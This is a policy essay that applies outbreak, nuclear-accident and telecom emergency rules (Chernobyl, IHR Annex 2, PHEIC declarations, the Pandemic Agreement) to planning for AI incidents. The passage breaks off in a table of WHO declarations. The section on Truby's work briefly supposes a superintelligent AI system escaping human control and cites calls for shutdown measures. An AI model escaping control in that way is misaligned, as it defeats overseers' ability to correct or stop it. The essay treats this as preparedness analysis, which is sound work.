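# Triggers, severity scales and coordinators agreed in advance: what pandemic, nuclear and telecommunications agreements offer for AI incidents

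## Why agree on triggers and severity levels before an emergency?

Several international agreements settle in advance which events a country must report in a cross-border emergency, how officials grade them, who may declare an emergency and who coordinates the response. The best-known rules cover disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, and a smaller treaty covers emergency telecommunications. Lawyers and policy researchers now propose similar rules for AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm (legal definitions differ). The case for agreeing early rests largely on emergencies in which nobody had done so, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a standard example.

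Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a turbine test in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On Monday morning, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear power station, north of Stockholm, put his foot in a radiation detector for a routine check and got a high reading. Forsmark's managers assumed the leak was their own and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

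Sweden then moved quickly. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard of the readings at about 10 a.m., and its emergency task force met at 10.30 under existing plans. The defence research institute heard of the presumed release at 12.15 and analysed an air filter from its Stockholm station, part of its network for verifying bans on nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had come from the Soviet Union, and by about 1 p.m. the Swedes had listed five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

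Moscow denied everything for six hours. According to The Citizen (2018), it gave way only when it learned that the Swedes were preparing a report for the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). At 9.02 p.m. Moscow time, close to 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor, measures were under way, the victims were getting help and a commission had been set up. The statement did not give the time of the accident or the amount of radioactivity, and it offered no advice. Allowing for the two-hour time difference indicated by an hour-by-hour chronology from the nuclear archive Laka, the Swedish radiation authority had known nothing for more than 58 of those hours. It spent the other nine working out what the Soviet government could have told it by telephone. No treaty obliged Moscow to make that call. Chernobyl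 exposed this gap, as The Option Space points out in a review of past crises, and within five months governments had agreed on a treaty to close it.

### Making someone tell, saying how bad it is, starting a response

A good deal went wrong that weekend, and a small vocabulary helps to keep the failures apart.

A *trigger* is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges someone to report, declare or act once it is met. The alarm on Forsmark's gate monitors was a crude trigger, since the staff had to respond whether or not they believed it. Apparently no rule obliged anyone at the radiation institute to check its own gauges. Some of its 25 permanent stations registered a rise in radiation on 27 April, a full day before Forsmark raised the alarm, but the institute began to collect their readings systematically only afterwards.

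A *notification* is the formal report of an event to a government or international body within a set time. *Contact points* are the named offices, reachable at all hours, that send and receive notifications for a country or company. Both are meant to ensure that someone reports an event, but the report reaches only the people in the reporting chain. Staff at a monitoring station in Mikołajki, in northeastern Poland, detected the cloud on 28 April and informed their headquarters in Warsaw at once, but according to Polskie Radio, the Polish authorities did not tell the public for many hours.

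A *severity scale* ranks how bad events are, using ordered levels with criteria for placing an event in each. The Swedish institute's account shows why one might be useful. Swedish organisations published different quantities in different units (rem, rad, gray, sievert, becquerel), and the public took the mismatched numbers for contradictions. Officials called the individual risk negligible while telling farmers to keep their cows indoors. Up to 2,000 callers a day got through to the institute, and many more did not. This happened under a policy of complete openness, so more openness would not have prevented the confusion.

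Then somebody has to start a response. A *declaration* is a named authority's decision that an event is an emergency of a defined kind, and a *coordinator* is the person or body named in advance to bring the responders together. When the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough, according to a chapter on past crises that the think tank Chatham House published in March 2026. Everyone knew by then that something was badly wrong, but the trusts had no one to tell them what to do.

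Lawmakers can provide for one of these jobs and neglect the others. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says this has happened with AI: California, New York and the European Union have written incident reporting into law, "but reporting is not response", and no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### When is a warning worth its cost?

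Anyone who holds an uncertain report might miss a serious event by staying silent, or raise a false alarm by warning about an event that turns out to be harmless. With the same evidence, changing the threshold for warning to make one error less common makes the other more common.

The Swedish institute's list of publications for 1986 includes a report on a false alarm at the Forsmark plant on 6 March, less than eight weeks before the real one. The radiation in the real alarm was genuine, but staff wrongly suspected a leak at the plant. While they looked for it, they prepared for a possible shutdown of the reactors and a cut of 500 megawatts in power sales to Norway.

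A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the chance that the event is serious, *H* the harm that an early warning would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Then warn when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that *H* is fifty times *C*. The rule then favours a warning as soon as *p* passes 1/50, or 2%. To see why, imagine a hundred separate reports, each with a 2% chance of being serious, and a warning every time. About two of the hundred are real, and the warnings avoid 2 × 50*C* = 100*C* of harm. The hundred warnings cost 100*C*. At 2% the books balance, and above it warning wins. (This charges *C* for every warning, including the justified ones. Charging it only for the false ones moves the threshold to 1/51, which is no different in practice.)

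Under this rule, someone who warns at a 2% probability will be wrong about 98 times in 100 and still right to have warned, though the public may not see it that way. Repeated false alarms also lower *H*, because people who have stopped listening take no precautions. In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, the columnist Thomas Friedman writes that he would sooner be remembered as the boy who cried wolf for nothing than be eaten. That is a defensible view of which error is worse for AI. But in the fable the wolf does come, after the villagers have learned to ignore the boy, so a warning system has to stay credible even after false alarms.

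*C* can be large even when an alarm is justified. A fall in foreign tourism was one of Sweden's main economic losses from Chernobyl, and the institute attributed it partly to foreign reports that greatly exaggerated the country's radiation levels.

*H* depends on timing. Sweden's most effective measure in 1986 was to protect milk. Radioactive iodine settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. The institute set limits early and had farmers keep their cows in the sheds until measurements cleared a region. Even where the fallout was heavy, high readings for iodine in dairy milk were then about 0.2 kilobecquerels per litre, a tenth of the limit. The measure works only before cows eat the grass and children drink the milk, so with every day of delay, some harm that could have been avoided has already happened. Sweden was lucky that in most of the country the grazing season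 had barely begun.

Suppose *H* starts at fifty times *C* and halves every twelve hours. The probability needed to justify a warning is then 2% at the outset, 4% after twelve hours, 8% after a day and 32% after two days. After about 68 hours, coincidentally the length of the Soviet silence, *H* has shrunk to *C*, and under the simple rule even certainty no longer justifies a warning. Real harms do not decay so neatly, and the Swedish limits on grazing still did a great deal of good after a delay of more than two days. Still, officials who wait for better evidence are relying on *p* to rise faster than *H* falls, which is unlikely in a fast emergency.

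*C* also depends on who receives the warning. It is much lower for a confidential call to a foreign contact point than for a public declaration that empties hotels. If *C* is a twentieth as large for the call, and the call secures most of the same benefit, the threshold for making it drops from 2% to roughly 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to set separate triggers, so that thin evidence is enough for notification but declarations, and any special powers that go with them, require stronger evidence.

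### What is gained and lost by fixing the rule early

This arithmetic is simple but hard to do during an emergency, because *p*, *H* and *C* are all in dispute and the people who know most about *p* often bear most of *C*. A warning would have embarrassed the Soviet leadership, while its benefits would have gone largely to Swedes, Finns and Poles. If governments agree on a threshold beforehand, when none of them knows who will have the next accident, the decision to warn depends less on the judgment of whoever has it.

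Agreeing on limits in advance also saves time. The Swedish institute already had a limit for iodine in food from earlier recommendations and used it. For much else, it lacked the time and information for a proper cost-benefit analysis, so it relied on common sense and rules of thumb. But the institute also notes that the measures and limits various countries improvised still agreed reasonably well. Experts who share training and a guiding principle can get quite far without limits agreed in advance. It is doubtful that AI specialists in rival countries and companies have that much in common.

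The main drawback of agreeing on triggers in advance is that they may not fit the emergency that occurs. People write rules for the emergency they can picture, and Sweden had pictured an accident at a Swedish reactor. Its regional emergency plans covered only the five counties, out of 24, that had major nuclear installations. A broader provision filled the gap. Under it, the national task force would meet for any emergency in which the public's exposure to radiation mattered, whatever the source. A trigger based on effects can catch an event nobody foresaw, which a trigger based on a particular cause would probably miss. But broad triggers are also vague, which makes them easier to evade or abuse.

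The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a libertarian think tank's response to the current talk of AI emergencies, warns that emergency powers can be abused. Many US state laws define a disaster so broadly that any "man-made" threat to life or property may qualify, and a declaration can then let a governor suspend regulations or commandeer property. Several states cut back such powers after COVID-19, but only once governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato therefore wants limits on AI emergencies set in advance: objective triggers, expiry within a short window such as 14 days unless the legislature ratifies the declaration, and a list of permitted powers. It would not accept a laboratory's internal warning as a trigger without independent scrutiny. That standard is reasonable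 for seizing property but would be far too high for a telephone call to another government.

### Truby's argument

*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, a short article published in TIME in December 2025, most plainly states the claim that the older agreements can serve for AI. Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the Centre for International Law of the National University of Singapore, argues in it that AI governance has concentrated on prevention and neglected response, and that existing international rules already contain the components of a response plan. In his view, governments have the legal tools and need only agree how and when to use them. He presented the article as a preview of research on disaster law.

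He names four models. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on health events that may cross borders, allow the World Health Organization to declare a global emergency and coordinate action. The nuclear accident treaties require rapid notification when radiation could spread across borders. Telecommunications agreements remove legal barriers so that relief workers can quickly switch on emergency satellite equipment. Cybercrime conventions set up contact points that police can reach at any hour.

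Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that is caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders, and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". He adds that the definition must cover events in which AI is only suspected of involvement, or is one of several plausible causes, because the early signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof of AI's role might come late or never.

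His international plan has five elements:

- common triggers and a basic severity scale, with criteria for cases where officials credibly suspect AI involvement but cannot prove it;
- a global coordinator who can convene people quickly, with support from technical experts, law enforcement and disaster specialists;
- compatible reporting systems through which countries and companies can exchange essential information "in minutes, not days";
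- crisis communication over authenticated analogue channels such as radio, in case the digital ones are down or untrustworthy;
- a list of continuity and containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

He would place all this in the United Nations. Each country would name a contact point for AI emergencies, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, align its sector plans with incident management standards, and hold joint exercises. It would also register trusted senders and alert templates in advance, and move sooner to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

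Others have reached similar conclusions. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. *The Need for Crisis Preparedness as an Arm of AI Governance*, by a humanitarian worker, makes much the same case as Truby and adds the example of the cluster system, which aid agencies built after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and which names a lead agency in advance for shelter, health and other sectors. Truby goes further in a later TIME article, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. According to a summary by the Centre for International Law, NUS, it calls for warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single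 authorised channel for dealing with a system that has escaped human control.

Truby's inclusion of suspected cases fits the warning rule well. If *H* is large and falling, it is right to act on a modest *p*, and a plan that waited for forensic certainty would hardly ever operate in time. The third condition in his definition, that the event exceeds a country's capacity, causes more difficulty. It suits a declaration, which others can make, but as a trigger for notification it would leave the country in trouble to judge its own competence. In the first days after Chernobyl, the Soviet government could have said, and may have believed, that it was coping. Notification would therefore have to rely heavily on the lower levels of the severity scale, where he gives the least detail.

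It is also unclear how much of the older agreements' success came from their subject matter. Sweden could detect the Chernobyl accident without Moscow's cooperation because radiation set off an alarm a thousand kilometres away, and the isotopes and wind revealed the source within hours. An AI failure may leave no comparable trace. Truby acknowledges that it could look like an ordinary outage, and the humanitarian worker points out that it could spread through connected networks in minutes. Sweden's task force assembled in half an hour, which was fast in 1986 but could be too slow for such a failure.

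## When must a country report an outbreak, and who declares an international emergency?

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the oldest of Truby's four models, and for most of their history they covered only a short list of diseases. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the first version in 1969. It covered six diseases, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a news release from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. Countries then had to report cases of only those three diseases.

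Officials seldom argue about whether a disease is on such a list, but the list cannot include a disease that nobody has seen. In November 2002, people in Guangdong, in southern China, began to fall ill with a severe pneumonia that doctors later named SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome). China had no duty under the Regulations to report it, and its government made no official report to WHO until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangdong to a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Roughly 8,000 people fell ill worldwide and almost 800 died. According to PAHO, WHO's members had called for a revision of the Regulations in 1995 because travel and trade were growing and new diseases were appearing. They finished it in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak.

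Since the revision, countries must report any event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), not only listed diseases. The current text, reproduced in full in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), defines "event" to include an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease, so the duty can begin before anyone is ill. It applies whatever the origin of the disease. Like Sweden's in 1986, this trigger is based on effects, and Annex 2 of the Regulations is meant to make it less vague.

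### Two lists and four questions

Annex 2 is a flowchart. Officials who learn of an event in their country first decide which of three groups it belongs to.

A country must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS because, according to the annex, any such case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact on public health. Two of the four questions that officials must ask about other events cover these same points, so the drafters have in effect answered them in advance for these four diseases.

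Officials must always assess cases of certain other diseases but need not always report them. These diseases are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, and any others of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. Countries once had to report every case of cholera, yellow fever and pneumonic plague. Dropping that requirement seems right, because cholera is routine in some countries and alarming in others, and reporting every case would make the alarming ones harder to notice.

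Everything else of potential international concern makes up the third group, including events whose cause nobody knows. Officials put these events through the same four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious? The answer is yes if cases or deaths are numerous for the place, season or population, if the event could have a high impact even with few cases so far, or if the country needs outside help to investigate or control it.
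2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? An unknown agent counts, and so do an odd route of transmission, patients sicker than doctors would expect, and the return of a disease that the country had eliminated.
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? Officials look for links to similar events abroad and for anything that could carry the disease over a border, such as a patient who has recently travelled.
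4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? Officials ask whether similar events have led to restrictions before, whether exported or imported goods may be the source, whether the event is tied to an international gathering or a tourist area, and whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information.

A country must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the four questions, which is the case for eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers. With fewer than two, it does not notify "at this stage" but must reassess when it learns more. Each question breaks down into two to four smaller ones, eleven in all, and a "yes" to any of these counts as a "yes" to the larger question.

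The fourth question is odd because it concerns how other governments will react and has little to do with health. A country that expects a trade ban has a strong motive to stay silent, but under Annex 2 that expectation counts towards the duty to report.

Answering the questions still requires judgment, because "serious" and "significant" have no numerical thresholds and the examples in the annex are non-binding guidance. Two honest officials could disagree, and an official who would rather not report has some room to avoid it, as the first news of what became COVID-19 illustrates.

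### Wuhan, 31 December 2019

On 31 December 2019, the health commission of Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China, announced 27 cases of viral pneumonia. Many of the patients were linked to one seafood market, and seven were seriously ill. The commission reported no deaths and knew of no infected medical staff. It had found no clear evidence that the illness spread from person to person, and it had not identified the cause.

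Since nobody had identified the agent, the always-notify list did not apply, and the cluster fell into the third group.

The second question, whether the event is unusual, is the easiest. The answer is yes, because the annex's first example of an unusual event is one with an unknown agent.

The answer to the fourth question is nearly as clear. SARS was an obvious precedent for an unexplained pneumonia in China, and in 2003 WHO had advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Guangdong and Hong Kong. Similar events had therefore led to restrictions, which is enough for a yes. Inquiries from abroad, which began almost at once, would also have been enough.

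A cautious official would judge the outbreak serious, but an official could also defend the opposite judgment. Twenty-seven cases of pneumonia are not many for a large city in winter. But a quarter of the patients were severely ill, and the guidance tells officials to consider potential impact, with dense population as one of the factors.

The answer on international spread is "no", or at most "don't know", because the commission had reported no patients with a history of foreign travel, no linked cases abroad and no clear transmission between people.

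The answers are two firm yeses, one probable yes and one no, so China had to notify WHO. This conclusion does not depend on whether the disease was contagious, which was the hardest thing to establish in those first days. To avoid notifying, an official would have had to deny both that the cluster was serious and that it resembled SARS. Annex 2 makes such a denial hard to defend, but still possible.

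The 2024 amendments added "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" to the third group. For Wuhan, this would only have removed the excuse for not using the flowchart. Such a cluster still needs two yes answers before a country must report it, because the amendments did not move it to the always-notify list.

### Who has to tell whom, and how fast

Each country has a National IHR Focal Point, which sends urgent messages to WHO on the country's behalf. It also collects information from the parts of government responsible for disease surveillance, border posts, clinics and hospitals, and passes WHO's messages back to them. WHO has its own contact points. Countries confirm their focal points' contact details every year, and WHO shares the list with all of them.

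The main time limits in WHO's text are these:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a report of an urgent event | National health authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO of an event that meets the Annex 2 test | National IHR Focal Point | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Answer WHO's request to verify a report from another source | The country concerned | 24 hours, both for a first reply and for the information it has |
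| Tell WHO about a risk abroad, for example after finding an imported case | Any other country | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Agree with the Director-General on whether the event is a PHEIC | The country concerned | 48 hours |

The 24-hour limit for notification starts only once officials have assessed the event, so the common description of the duty as "24 hours" is misleading. If officials take the full 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify, they will notify 72 hours after the news reached the capital, slightly longer than the Soviet silence after Chernobyl. Under Annex 1, which covers the capacities each country must maintain, countries should notify "immediately" after the assessment, so a government that took the full 24 hours to notify would follow the letter of one provision but neglect another. Local clinics and health offices must also report "immediately",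 with no limit in hours, and a good deal of time can pass before a doctor realises that several odd cases are connected.

Officials who lack the information to complete the flowchart have a weaker duty. They should still keep WHO advised and consult it on what to do. Until 2024, this article used "may" instead of "should".

WHO can consider reports from other sources without waiting for a government to come forward, and can ask the government concerned to verify them. It must then offer to help assess the event. If the government declines the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO should share the information it has with other countries. Before the amendments, this "should" was also a "may".

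A government that does notify WHO gets some confidentiality in return, which limits the harm if its first report is mistaken. WHO may not make the information generally available to other countries until at least one of four conditions is met: it has declared an emergency; it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally; the evidence suggests that control measures will probably fail or that the country cannot carry them out; or the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate controls. Before then, WHO can still send individual facts in confidence to countries that need them to respond.

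The Regulations set no fines and create no tribunal that can compel a state to appear. Countries in a dispute negotiate, or go to arbitration if both have accepted it. A committee on implementation, added in 2024, must work in a "non-punitive" way.

### The Director-General decides

Only the Director-General of WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and a notification alone does not create one. The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Both conditions concern what could happen, so the Director-General can declare a PHEIC before the disease has crossed a border.

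The Director-General first makes a preliminary assessment and consults the country where the event is occurring. If they agree that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee which measures to recommend. If they have not agreed after 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency. Its members are experts the Director-General chooses for that event, including at least one nominated by the affected country. That country may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The Director-General makes the final decision, and the affected country cannot veto it. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, the country's information, the Annex 2 flowchart, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and interference with traffic.

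In May 2026 WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) before convening a committee. An outbreak notice from WHO (2026) reports that on 15 May Uganda confirmed a case of Ebola disease that had come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where laboratories had found the Bundibugyo virus in eight samples. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) formally determined on 17 May that the outbreak was a PHEIC. In remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May, Tedros explained that he had consulted both countries' health ministers and that the matter was urgent. He said he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

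The Regulations are not quite clear on whether the committee must meet before the Director-General declares an emergency. One paragraph of Article 12, which WHO cited, has the committee advise on measures after the Director-General and the country have agreed that there is an emergency. Another lists the committee's advice among the things to consider in deciding whether there is one. Tedros's reading, that he can declare an emergency before the committee meets, is more useful in a fast outbreak, but it depends on the affected governments agreeing. If a government disputes the emergency, the committee has to meet first.

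After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue *temporary recommendations*. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", so governments do not have to follow them, although the duty to report is binding. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration (the Assembly is the yearly meeting of WHO's member states).

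The advice can still be very detailed. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) gave the first set for the Ebola outbreak on 22 May. allAfrica's *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee On the Epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reproduces the set that Tedros issued after a second meeting on 18 August. This set sorts countries by the risk they face. By then, only the Congo had community spread, and WHO rated the risk there as "very high". Tedros advised its government to declare or maintain a health emergency under its own laws, run an emergency operations centre under the head of state or another responsible authority, and keep to a single national plan covering contact tracing, laboratory tests, safe burials and other tasks. WHO (2026) announced a further update on 27 November.

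Beyond the advice, a declaration lifts the limits on sharing the affected country's reports. WHO must then coordinate the international response and help countries obtain medicines, vaccines and equipment. Otherwise, the declaration is a signal that governments, donors and companies can heed or ignore.

### A level above the emergency

WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC in January 2020. allAfrica's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, a text from WHO, describes the declaration as the highest global alarm available under international law at the time. The Director-General's use of the word "pandemic" that March got far more attention but had no legal effect, because the Regulations had no such category.

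The amendments of June 2024 created one. A *pandemic emergency* is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and meets four criteria together:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it;
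- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The WHO Director-General must first determine that an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), then decide separately whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The definition of a pandemic emergency includes outbreaks at "high risk" of exceeding health systems' capacity, so he can declare one before hospitals are full. In 2026, Director-General Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

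The second criterion is close to Truby's condition that an AI emergency must exceed a country's capacity to cope. The health rules require overwhelmed capacity only at the highest level of alert. A country that is coping well may still have to report an outbreak, because needing outside help is only one of several ways to reach a "yes" on one question in Annex 2.

The Regulations attach few extra consequences to a pandemic emergency compared with any other PHEIC. Temporary recommendations are non-binding in both cases, and the new provisions on fair access to medicines and vaccines apply to both.

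The amendments also require each country to name a National IHR Authority, which coordinates the implementation of the Regulations at home. A single body may serve as both authority and focal point. Distinguishing the two roles is sensible because a focal point can pass on messages at any hour but may have no authority over ministries such as transport or agriculture. Countries must now change their laws or administrative arrangements where the new authority needs it.

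The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Under an unusual procedure, they bind every party to the Regulations that does not object in time, as South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, explains. Most governments had ten months to reject them or enter reservations. Four countries had until March 2026 because they had rejected earlier amendments, one of which shortened these periods. For any of the four that did not object, the start date is 19 September 2026.

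The United States and Italy formally rejected the amendments, according to *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, a report by the Italian news agency 9colonne. South Centre adds that a few other countries did the same. The American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected that the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy". The text gives this objection limited support, since WHO's recommendations remain advice and Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. States are, however, bound to report, to maintain certain capacities and to designate the responsible bodies. A government could reasonably fear the political pressure that comes with a declaration, but that pressure existed before 2024.

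A country that rejects the amendments keeps the earlier version, which has the same four questions and 24-hour deadline. The position of the United States is less clear, because it also gave a year's notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. That year has passed, but CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported in May that WHO had not confirmed the departure, that the United States owed about $260 million in dues, and that diplomats broadly preferred to leave its status unclear. Argentina has also announced its withdrawal, which WHO had not confirmed either.

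### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, sets out the material consequences of a pandemic emergency. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, manufacturers that join a planned scheme would, in a pandemic emergency, give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. They would donate at least 10% of production and provide the rest at affordable prices. For a PHEIC that is not a pandemic emergency, the Agreement sets no percentage and leaves the terms to an annex.

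If this ever takes effect, the Director-General's choice between the two levels will determine where a fifth of the vaccine supply goes. Both sides will probably lobby over that choice, and the four criteria leave plenty of room for disagreement.

The Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing scheme does not operate yet. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive a share of the products that companies develop from them. The annex that was to set its terms was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but negotiators missed that date and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

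The main dispute is over enforcement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries reply that nobody can enforce obligations on anonymous users, so they would be giving away their data with no assurance of vaccines. The dispute concerns what a country gets for reporting promptly, which the 2005 Regulations largely left open.

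Even the scope is unsettled. The draft that negotiators took into their September meeting defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators had yet to agree on whether to add a list of pathogens or exclude influenza. Under the draft definition, the new alarm level, a pandemic emergency, would also help determine which samples countries have to share, years before any alarm is raised.

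WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November after a ninth round of talks, gives May 2027 as the new target for the annex. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. The Agreement needs sixty ratifications to enter into force and, unlike the amendments to the Regulations, will bind only the countries that ratify it.

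## How well have the health triggers worked?

Annex 2 is useful only if officials in different countries give similar answers about similar events. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this that WHO paid for soon after the revised Regulations took effect. The researchers sent ten short, invented scenarios to the focal points of 193 countries, and 142 replied. Each focal point answered Annex 2's four questions for every scenario and then decided whether to notify WHO. Seven public health experts did the same exercise, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five of them agreed on it.

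By that standard, five of the ten events needed notifying and four did not. The experts could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people. The typical focal point recognised four of the five notifiable events but correctly dismissed only two of the other four. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, compared with the 5 an official would have scored by answering "notify" every time.

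Focal points mostly agreed when common sense was enough, for example that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. They had the most trouble with the question about international spread, which accounted for five of the ten answers that divided them most. One scenario described a pneumonia resembling SARS that had killed health workers. Such a disease could plainly spread internationally, but the examples in the annex focus more on the circumstances of the event, such as links abroad, than on how contagious the disease is. The first reports from Wuhan raised the same difficulty ten years later.

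Two yes answers are supposed to mean notification, but about 64% of respondents broke this rule at least once, and 15% of all decisions went against it. The results would have been worse if everyone had followed it. The typical focal point would then have dismissed only one of the four events that did not need notifying, without catching significantly more of those that did. At least in this anonymous survey, where nobody had an outbreak to hide, the officials' judgment corrected for a rule that is too broad.

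Even the always-notify list did not produce complete agreement. One scenario was a case of wild polio, which every country must report. For each of the five notifiable events, at most 91% of focal points said they would report it, so at least 9% did not say they would report the polio case. The survey still made them answer the four questions about it, which may have confused some of them.

Under the warning rule, a false alarm rate of one in two can be acceptable, because a confidential report to WHO does little harm, but this depends on how many reports arrive. If five in every hundred events that officials assess need notifying, then at the survey's rates WHO would receive reports of four of those five, along with about 48 reports it did not need.

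*Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts only 24 American events that WHO had posted on its secure website by December 2011, half of them connected with influenza. In a later study, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents had never sent WHO a notification. Only 5% said they had ever decided against sending one, and one reason they gave was "maybe fear of its impact".

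Haustein and colleagues mention a WHO audit that found focal points were not yet a major source of early information. They suspect the causes are weak surveillance, poor communication within countries and political or economic pressure, more than the annex itself. That seems right, because a focal point may know exactly what to report and still have nothing to send if no clinic has told it anything. Clearer questions in the annex would still help. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) also recommended more prescriptive criteria and better training.

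### Where the time goes

In 2021, public health researchers proposed a target for measuring these delays, called 7-1-7. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, report it to a responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of that report. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up coordination. The one-day target is for telling a health authority within the country, so it does not measure how quickly governments tell WHO.

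In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers a much larger set of events from Thailand.

| Target | Five countries, 2018–22 (41 events) | Thailand, 2024–25 (1,435 events) |
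|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Report within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Complete early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because officials in the five countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, while the Thai study included every event that met national criteria. But Thailand's figures show how delays accumulate across steps. Each of the three steps succeeded between 73% and 85% of the time, but all three succeeded together only half the time.

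In the five countries, reporting was the quickest step. The median delay was zero days, so at least half of the events reached a health authority on the day somebody first recorded them. Detection took a median of six days, and 157 days in one case. Most of the obstacles to detection were in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Outbreaks of frightening diseases met the targets most often. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did, perhaps because people tend not to treat measles as an emergency.

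A legal deadline for notification therefore applies to a step that is already fairly fast. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), WHO was alerted on 5 May 2026 to an unknown illness with high mortality in the Congo, where four health workers had already died within four days. Laboratory confirmation took ten more days. WHO warned in its first recommendations that GeneXpert, a rapid testing platform, cannot detect this species of Ebola virus. By 20 May there were almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths, and WHO expected more because the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected the outbreak.

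### The record of declarations

WHO declared nine public health emergencies of international concern between April 2009 and November 2026.

| Emergency | First report to WHO | Declaration | End |
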